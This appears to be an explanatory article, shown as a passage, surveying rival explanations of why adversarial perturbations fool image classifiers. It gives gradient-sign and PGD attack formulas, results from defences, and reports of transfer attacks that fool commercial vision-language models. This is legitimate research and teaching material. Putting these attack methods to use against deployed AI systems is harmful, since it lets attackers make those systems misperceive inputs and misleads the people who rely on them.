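# Why adversarial perturbations cause misclassification: the spatial-discontinuity explanation and its rivals

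## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what an explanation must cover

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The best-known cases come from image classification. A neural network labels a photograph correctly, someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network names a different object, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs by about 0.0065 on average, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered photograph in their figure an ostrich.

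Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation of why adversarial perturbations cause misclassification has been widely accepted. The candidates include the near-linear behaviour of networks, the geometry of the boundaries between classes, patterns in the data that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, spurious correlations, abrupt differences between the effects of neighbouring image regions, interference between features that share neurons, and spare dimensions in the input.

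### Classifiers, losses and budgets

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, x, with one entry per pixel (three per pixel in colour). A classifier is a function f that maps x to one of k labels. A neural network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A standard last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another.

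The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in ordinary training, computes this gradient efficiently.

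A norm measures how small a perturbation δ is. The max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual max-norm budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Each picture has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. The usual Euclidean budget on the same pictures is 0.5, which is a much weaker threat.

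These budgets only crudely approximate human perception. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) leave better measures of perceptual similarity to future work. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 handwritten digits, researchers commonly use a budget of 0.25 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person can see a change of this size but still reads the digit easily. A budget above 0.5 is not a useful test, because an attacker can then turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

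Researchers pose the attacker's problem in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l. Formally, they minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its valid range. Most later work fixes a maximum perturbation size and looks for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most.

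### The gradient-sign attack and its iterated form

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest method for the fixed-budget problem, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a three-pixel image with gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.01) and ε = 0.01, the perturbation would be (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the loss would rise by roughly 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.01) = 0.0071. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the max-norm budget could raise it more. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this single step made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

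The loss of a real network bends, though, and a direction that looked best at the starting image may be a poor one further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and clips pixels to the valid brightness range after each step. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used typical settings of 20 steps with α = ε/4. Without the projection, those steps could move a pixel five times as far as the limit allows.

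Mądry and colleagues found that one defended CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM but only 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find perturbations with much higher loss, though they granted that isolated ones could exist.

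### The facts to be explained

Five findings recur across the literature, and a good explanation should fit all of them.

- Adversarial examples exist for essentially every kind of neural network, and for much simpler models too. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked logistic regression, which does little more than add up weighted pixels. Their model confused 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s before the attack and 99% after it. Depth alone can't be the culprit.

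- Random noise of equal size does almost nothing. One of the small MNIST networks in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments misread about 2% of untouched test digits. Perturbations made for it, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, raised the error to 100%; Gaussian noise of that size left it at 2.2%. They also added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% right. What matters is the direction of the change far more than its size.

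- Perturbations transfer, but only in part. The same perturbations produced 26.2% error on a network with different layer sizes and the same training images, and 5.9% on a network of the original design that had learned from entirely different images. After Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figures rose to 98% and 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size still gave under 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues add that when two models both fall for an example, they often give the same wrong label. A theory that treats each network's errors as private accidents has trouble here, and so does one that predicts perfect transfer.

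- To a person, the perturbations look like noise. In the logistic-regression case the most damaging perturbation is known exactly, since it follows from the signs of the model's weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

- Adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, works partly and at a price.

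The last of these needs more detail. Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which PGD approximates for each training image, and the outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD, whereas the same wide architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Network capacity also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label. The kind of perturbation used in training matters too. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, training on FGSM examples cut the error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on images with a random ±ε added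 to each pixel left it at 86.2%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large ε had no resistance to PGD. An explanation of adversarial perturbations should cover why adversarial training helps, why it only partly works, and why it lowers accuracy on clean images.

Gorton and Lewis list two more findings to explain. Adversarially trained networks have internal units that people find easier to interpret, and networks trained only on perturbed images, labeled with the wrong classes the perturbations induce, classify ordinary images correctly. The second finding is more surprising, and it has shaped much of the debate since 2019.

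Classifiers are less vulnerable than they were in those early experiments, but attacks still often succeed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its 98 CIFAR-10 entries for the 8/255 budget, dating from 2018 to 2024. The most robust entry classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model. That entry comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal activations of an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same method reached 62.12% accuracy under attack. Vision-language models, which answer in text about a picture, can be attacked even by someone who has no access to their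 weights and must rely on perturbations that transfer from other models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a perturbed panda that commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe as a dog. There is some sign of improvement between generations, since small GPT-5 models resisted attacks on paired images and text better than small GPT-4.1 models did in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026). The results for vision-language models can't be compared with the RobustBench figures, because the attackers had different access and different goals.

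### Three questions that people run together

"Why do adversarial perturbations work?" can mean at least three things, and the classifier of 3s and 7s is simple enough to show how they differ.

One question is why adversarial inputs exist at all. The answer lies in the trained function and its input space. This classifier adds up hundreds of weighted pixels, so hundreds of tiny changes can add up to a large one. Another question is why a given perturbation succeeds on a given image. That depends on which pixels moved, how much each contributed to the score, and how close the image already was to the decision boundary. A third question is why the model learned to be vulnerable, when other weights might have separated the digits as well and resisted perturbations better. Answering it requires looking at the data, the loss and the training procedure.

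Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. A complete record of how one perturbation moved an image of a panda across the decision boundary would not show why training put the boundary there. A proof that adversarial examples must exist near most images need not identify the one that a particular attack will find. Some, but not all, of the apparent disagreement between the rival explanations arises because they address different questions.

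### Interventions on an image

Explaining a particular error means finding its cause, so some researchers use the language of causal inference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. P(Y | X = a) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal a, while P(Y | do(X = a)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to a.

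Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and suppose the question is how much the grass contributes to the "dog" score. One could compare the scores of many photographs with and without grass. But pictures with grass differ in other ways too: the light is different, and people take more pictures of dogs in parks than in kitchens. An intervention avoids the problem. Paint one patch of grass grey, leave every other pixel alone, run the network again, and record the change. If s(x) is the original score and R the region,

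effect of R = s(x) − s(x; do(R = grey))

If the score is 0.90 before and 0.82 after, the effect of that patch is 0.08. A negative effect would mean that the patch had been lowering the score. Classifiers suit such experiments unusually well because the experimenter can rerun the same network on the same image as often as needed.

The number may change if the region is filled with black or a blur instead of grey. A grey square is also unusual on a lawn, so part of the measured effect may be the network's response to the square. The effect of blanking two regions together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. The measurement describes only the network, not what makes an animal a dog.

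### Two senses of discontinuity

Writers on this subject use "discontinuous" in two senses. Szegedy and colleagues applied it to the mapping from input to output, because a very small change in the image can produce a large change in the answer. This use is loose, since a standard network's scores are mathematically continuous in the pixels and only the label jumps, at the decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues had found that the scores change steeply in certain directions.

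The other sense concerns the image plane. One can divide a photograph into a grid, blank each patch to measure its effect, and map the results. The map is smooth if neighbouring patches have similar effects, and spatially discontinuous if a patch that strongly supports "dog" sits beside one that strongly opposes it, with no change in the picture to account for the jump. The spatial explanation, which Ren, Wang and He proposed in 2022, concerns this sense.

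Neither kind of discontinuity implies the other. If a classifier's score is 1,000 times the average brightness of the image, brightening every pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 10, yet on an evenly lit picture every patch has the same effect as its neighbours. Another classifier could divide the image into a chessboard and compute 0.01 times the difference in average brightness between the white and black squares. Neighbouring squares would then have opposite effects all over the picture, but changing each pixel by at most 0.01 could move the score by no more than 0.0002.

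## 2013 to 2015: discontinuous mappings and the linearity account

### Discontinuity and pockets

Szegedy and colleagues used their attack to show that a network can recognise new photographs yet mislabel images very close to those it learned from. This contradicted a common assumption in computer vision, and they concluded that networks learn "fairly discontinuous" mappings from input to output.

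To find their perturbations they minimised a single sum,

c · ‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l)

where l is the wrong label they wanted and c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, kept every pixel in its valid range, and searched over c for a small perturbation that still produced l. This finds the true minimum if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so even smaller perturbations may exist.

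They also attacked purely linear classifiers. On MNIST, reducing accuracy to zero took an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel for a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. Very strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the linear model's figure to 0.14 but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a small change in input could change a deep network's output. A Lipschitz constant is a number K such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K · d. They computed an upper bound on this constant for each of AlexNet's eight main layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. As they pointed out, a large bound allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist, and it doesn't explain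 why they would transfer. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group, adds the objection that a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, whereas the failure is local. The slides describe the finding more carefully, saying that the classifier "isn't perceptually continuous", since its scores can differ greatly between two images that look the same to a person.

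A network can classify nearly every test image correctly and still misclassify an image very close to each one. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that this happens because adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, spread through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that labels every irrational number correctly as positive or negative and every rational number wrongly. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier's measured accuracy is perfect, yet there are misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to any test case.

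The pockets hypothesis explains high test accuracy and why random noise is harmless, but it offers no mechanism. Tanay and Griffin ask why training would produce a rule as strange as their example, and Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often such pockets occur. The hypothesis also has trouble explaining transfer, because two separately trained networks would need pockets in the same places.

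Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether the pockets are that thin. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise at levels from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial distortion, and classified 100 noisy copies at each level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion to escape the wrong label completely. Adversarial images therefore occupy regions of some size, unlike rational numbers, although the regions around the original images were more stable.

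### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations cause misclassification because deep networks are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the networks' strong non-linearity.

Take a linear score, s(x) = w · x, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ changes it by w · δ. If no input may move by more than ε, the best choice is again a gradient-sign step, δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is

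w · δ = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The largest change to any pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, while the shift in the score grows with n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight has size 0.01 and each input moves by 1/255, a single brightness step, the score can shift by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, that is enough to lower the model's confidence in a correct answer from 95% to 5%.

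If each change instead has a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the shift has a standard deviation of ε · m · √n, about 0.015. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √n, here 388. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved the general result in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*: a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. The clearest success of the linear account is explaining why the direction of a change matters so much more than its size.

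The linearity account also explains why training on noisy images barely helps against adversarial perturbations. Noise with a mean of zero does not change w · x on average, so most noisy images are no harder to classify than clean ones. Adversarial training of a logistic regression, by contrast, subtracts ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) from the margin by which the model classifies each example correctly, which discourages weights with a large total absolute value.

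Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, come close because their designers build them that way to make training easier. A rectified linear unit, the most common kind of artificial neuron, passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones to zero. Engineers tune older sigmoid networks, whose units have an S-shaped response, so that the units operate mostly on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. If these choices also leave the network nearly linear around each image, then FGSM, an attack designed for linear models, should work on it.

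### Gradient-sign attacks, radial units and transfer

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 pixels, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15% and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple method as evidence for linearity. They also tracked one digit's scores along the gradient-sign direction and found that the scores were nearly piecewise linear and that the wrong answer was stable over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets.

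FGSM's success shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find many adversarial examples, but it misses many others. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. The network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. FGSM therefore failed on more than a third of the images, although an adversarial example almost always existed within the budget.

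Goodfellow and colleagues compared these models with a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF unit responds strongly to inputs near a stored template, and its response falls toward zero with distance, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as an input moves in the direction of its weights. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They also tested the models on 10,000 images of random noise, counting an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rates were 98.35% for a maxout network (built from piecewise-linear units), 59.8% for softmax regression and 0% for the RBF network.

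RBF units therefore reduce confident mistakes more than they reduce mistakes overall. They also generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attack, the networks fitted even their training images badly. The researchers saw a trade-off between how easy a model is to train and how well it resists perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation will fool another model if it points partly along that model's gradient and is large enough. This fits the jump in transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations. To explain why models agree on the *same* wrong label, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks all come to resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow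 models, softmax regression and an RBF network. Where both the maxout network and the shallow model were wrong, softmax regression chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network chose it 54.3% of the time. Their proposal predicts a gap in this direction, but 54.3% is a lot of agreement for a supposedly non-linear model. They attributed it to a strong linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, and claimed only that linearity explains a significant part of the mistakes that the models share.

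They also found evidence against two rival explanations. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve networks still had 91.1% error when the attack targeted the whole ensemble. The second was that classifiers never learn what real digits look like, in which case a model trained to represent the digits themselves should resist the attack. The one they tried had 97.5% error.

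### Controlled experiments on the proposed causes

Most of this evidence comes from attacking models that were already trained. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, instead tried to vary one suspected cause at a time and measure both accuracy and confidence under FGSM. They chose a weak attack because a strong one might shrink the differences between models. This choice makes their comparisons easier to interpret, but it leaves open whether any of the gains would hold under PGD.

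To test the linearity account, Li and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and varied only the weight decay. Stronger decay shrinks the weights, which should reduce the sum in the linear argument. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as ε grew, so no setting was clearly more robust, but the confidence curves were clearly separated. In their conference slides, they call the result "not conclusive at the accuracy level".

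Even the confidence result is weaker than it looks. Weight decay makes a network's slopes smaller without making the network less linear. In a linear softmax classifier, halving every weight and bias lowers confidence on both clean and attacked inputs but leaves every predicted label unchanged.

Li and colleagues next suspected the softmax, which forces the class probabilities to sum to one. A classifier with no "don't know" option must move probability to other classes whenever it becomes less sure of the right one. They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit and changed the loss to match. Confidence under attack fell, as they had predicted. Accuracy dropped faster with the sum-to-one constraint below ε of about 0.1, but above 0.1 it ended up lower without the constraint. The constraint seems to make it easier for weak attacks to displace the correct answer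 but harder for strong attacks to raise a wrong one.

Li and colleagues then removed both suspected causes together. They replaced the usual final layer with one that compares the network's internal features with stored patterns, using a bell-shaped similarity function much like an RBF unit, and whose outputs need not sum to one. With two versions of this layer, accuracy under strong FGSM levelled off well above that of the ordinary network. Li and colleagues concluded that the two causes have a larger effect together than separately. However, the new layer also differs from the old one in other ways. One version was slightly more accurate under attack than the other but much more confident, and they did not explain why.

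Their most telling experiment concerned the geometry of the categories. They built three datasets, each with 11 categories, 1,000 training images per category and 50 test images per category, and trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, from scratch on each:

- *Style*: the category is the photo-editing style. Two pictures of the same scene in different styles are often closer together than two pictures in the same style.
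- *Content*: the categories are 11 ordinary object classes from ImageNet.
- *Band*: each image is random noise within one of 11 brightness ranges, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47. Images in different categories are on average further apart than images in the same one.

Robustness rose with the ratio of between-category to within-category distance. The style classifier was the least robust, the content classifier came next, and the band classifier was the most robust. Robustness fell when Li and colleagues made the brightness bands overlap. They stressed that they had both increased and decreased the suspected cause, whereas most papers on defences show only that removing a problem helps. However, photographs and bands of noise differ in many ways besides this ratio, and Li and colleagues left a dataset with an adjustable ratio to future work.

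Two smaller tests also concerned geometry. On MNIST, robustness declined as the number of digit classes rose from two to ten, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. The second test followed from a guess that hard images force a network to build narrow "bridges" between separated parts of a category, and that adversarial examples lie on these bridges. They removed the CIFAR-10 images that ten shallow classifiers had all consistently misclassified. A network trained on the remaining images was more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on clean images. They describe this test as indirect and never observed a bridge.

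They judged that geometric factors cause adversarial examples more directly than factors such as the sum-to-one constraint, which mainly make the mistakes more confident.

### What linearity leaves open

Tanay and Griffin found a gap in the argument from ε · m · n. If an image is enlarged so that each pixel becomes four, and the weights stay the same size, the attacker's shift in the score quadruples, but so does the clean score, so the attacker is no better off. They tested this with two linear classifiers that distinguished 3s from 7s, one on 28-by-28-pixel images and the other on 200-by-200. Both had 2.7% error on clean digits. A change of about 0.16 per pixel made each classifier get 99% of the digits wrong, although the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

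Whether extra inputs help the attacker depends on how fast the clean score grows as inputs are added. If the weights are unrelated to the picture, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the clean score grows only with √n. In the photograph example, weights with random signs and pixel values around 0.5 would typically give a clean score of about 2, positive or negative, which a shift of 5.9 easily overturns. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved something similar for convolutional networks with random weights. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step changes the answer, and for typical inputs the step need only be of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs. Their proof makes the linear argument rigorous by showing that the output is small, the gradient is not, and the gradient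 hardly changes over the distance needed for the output to cross zero. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes the rectified linear unit. A more important limitation is that it covers only untrained networks, whose weights, unlike trained ones, are unrelated to the picture.

Some linear classifiers are hardly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker had to turn the right half mid-grey, at which point a person couldn't tell the classes apart either. By the linear argument, the classifier should have been fragile because it added up 5,000 pixels.

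Fawzi and colleagues constructed the opposite case, in which one class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. No linear classifier can use the orientation of the line, because averaged over all its possible positions a vertical line looks the same as a horizontal one. A linear classifier can still classify every image correctly by adding up the brightness, but changing each pixel by slightly more than a then fools it. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the distance between the average images of the two classes limits the robustness of any accurate linear classifier. That distance is about 71 for the black and white halves and 0.56 for line images of 28 by 28 pixels with a = 0.01. Since both classifiers are linear, this difference comes from the task.

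Robust deep networks turn out to be more linear than fragile ones. This is a further difficulty for the linearity account, because if excessive linearity made networks fragile, robust networks should be less linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around each image. When they penalised curvature directly, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Conversely, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that an input encoding intended to break up linearity did little on its own to improve robustness.

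An inequality in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) helps to sort this out. For any allowed perturbation δ,

|change in loss| ≤ |δ · ∇ₓL| + γ

where γ is the most that the loss departs from a straight line within the budget. A robust network needs both terms to be small. The calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues concerns the first term, which can be large in a perfectly linear model because many small slopes add up. Curvature makes matters worse through the second. "Too steep in too many inputs at once" would describe the danger better than "too linear".

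That still doesn't explain why the slopes are there. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays flat around every training image, so the architecture doesn't rule out a robust solution. Ordinary training doesn't require one, because it rewards only correct answers on the training images, and many different weights can produce those. Tanay and Griffin proposed that the decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data. From 2019, others pointed to predictive patterns in the images that a small change can reverse.

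## 2016 to 2021: decision boundaries and high-dimensional geometry

### Boundaries that tilt toward the data

If a classifier's score changes steeply in some direction, its decision boundary lies close by in that direction. Tanay and Griffin asked how a boundary could lie so close to nearly every image and still separate the classes well. They noted that real images fill only a small part of the input space. Training makes the boundary cross that part in the right place, but outside it the boundary can tilt until it is almost parallel to the data.

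Two inputs, a and b, are enough to show this. Suppose one class sits at a = −1 and the other at a = +1, and in both classes b varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. The vertical boundary a = 0 classifies every point correctly, and every point is a distance of 1 from it. The tilted boundary a + 100b = 0 would almost certainly have the same accuracy on a test set, because b would have to be ten standard deviations from zero to change a label. But the point (−1, 0) is only 1/√(1 + 100²), or about 0.01, from the tilted boundary, so an attacker can change its label by adding slightly more than 0.01 to b.

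Both boundaries here are straight lines over the same two inputs, but one is a hundred times more fragile than the other. This supports Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linearity account. With thousands of inputs instead of two, random noise would rarely cross even the tilted boundary.

For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle δ between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, which are a distance 2D apart, each average lies D · cos δ from the boundary. In the example above, δ is about 89.4°. The boundary can tilt with very little loss of accuracy. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, they calculated that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81°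 changes only 0.2% of the labels. It also brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary.

They proposed that training tilts the boundary by overfitting. Their evidence comes from support vector machines, linear classifiers that seek the widest gap between two classes. They returned to their images with a black or white right half and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme fits, the classifier accepted some training errors and deviated by about 3°. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, deviated by about 87° and was fooled by faint, noise-like perturbations. On handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation raised the angle from about 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest between these extremes.

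The perturbations for well-regularised linear classifiers were instead large enough to see, and they roughly followed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Tanay and Griffin therefore disagreed with Goodfellow and colleagues, who had seen no recognisable connection between the perturbations and the digits. The pair argued that the perturbations for deep networks are of the same kind as those for poorly regularised linear classifiers and are caused by a non-linear version of tilting, but their only evidence was that the two look alike.

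The geometric part of this account has held up better than the part about overfitting. If overfitting caused the tilt, more training data should reduce it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained small networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that extra data improved test accuracy without affecting robustness to ordinary attacks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the geometric part to adversarial training, conjecturing that such training removes the tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. This would explain why the perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks stay closer to the set of real images.

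### Errors in noise and errors nearby

If a classifier has a flat decision boundary and sometimes misclassifies very noisy copies of an image, it must also misclassify some point very close to the clean image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this relationship in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to ask whether adversarial examples are closer to clean images than the error rate in noise would predict.

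Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and that part has standard deviation σ however many inputs there are. The fraction μ of noisy copies that cross the boundary therefore fixes its distance d:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(μ) with probability μ. For μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away.

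The noise typically has length σ√n, where n is the number of input values. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.17 for three values, 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 39 for a photograph with 150,528 values. For the photograph, a 1% error rate under this noise implies a mistake at a distance of about 0.23, which is about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of that length, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each value by less than a sixth of one brightness step.

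Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images, the result was close to the formula's prediction. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

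One ImageNet example, a panda, shows a success and a limit of the formula. At σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula estimates that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" error, a kind of lemur, at 0.024. That is almost eight times closer, and the rate of poodle errors in noise could not be used to predict it.

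Ford and colleagues concluded that explaining why adversarial examples are so close doesn't require strange properties of the boundary. That's a fair reading of their measurements, but for a flat boundary, the error rate under noise and the distance to the boundary are two measurements of the same thing, and neither explains why training put the boundary there.

The relationship between errors in noise and adversarial examples can help test defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none reduced errors in noise. Those defences had only made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find.

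### Classifiers that withstand noise but not chosen perturbations

Random noise rarely exposes a fragile network, which seems odd if noise errors and adversarial examples are so closely related. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain this with a series of theorems in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. The simplest concerns a single point near a locally flat boundary. The probability that a random perturbation of a given length moves the point across the boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, even if the perturbation is several times longer than the distance to the boundary.

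They then drew data from two classes, separated them with a linear classifier, and assumed only that neither class is too concentrated in a small region. In high dimensions, with high probability, the classifier labels a point correctly and keeps that label under a large random perturbation, but a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation changes it. The gradient of the loss gives this tiny perturbation, which also changes the label of other points in the same class. Similar results hold for curved boundaries and more general data.

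They split three datasets into two-class problems and trained a separate convolutional network on each. For ImageNet they used two existing 1,000-class networks. They attacked every image, then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. The table gives results for images outside the training set. The random columns show the share of vulnerable images whose classification changed under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations.

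| Dataset | Input values | Vulnerable to attack | Random, up to 2× | Random, up to 5× | Random, up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
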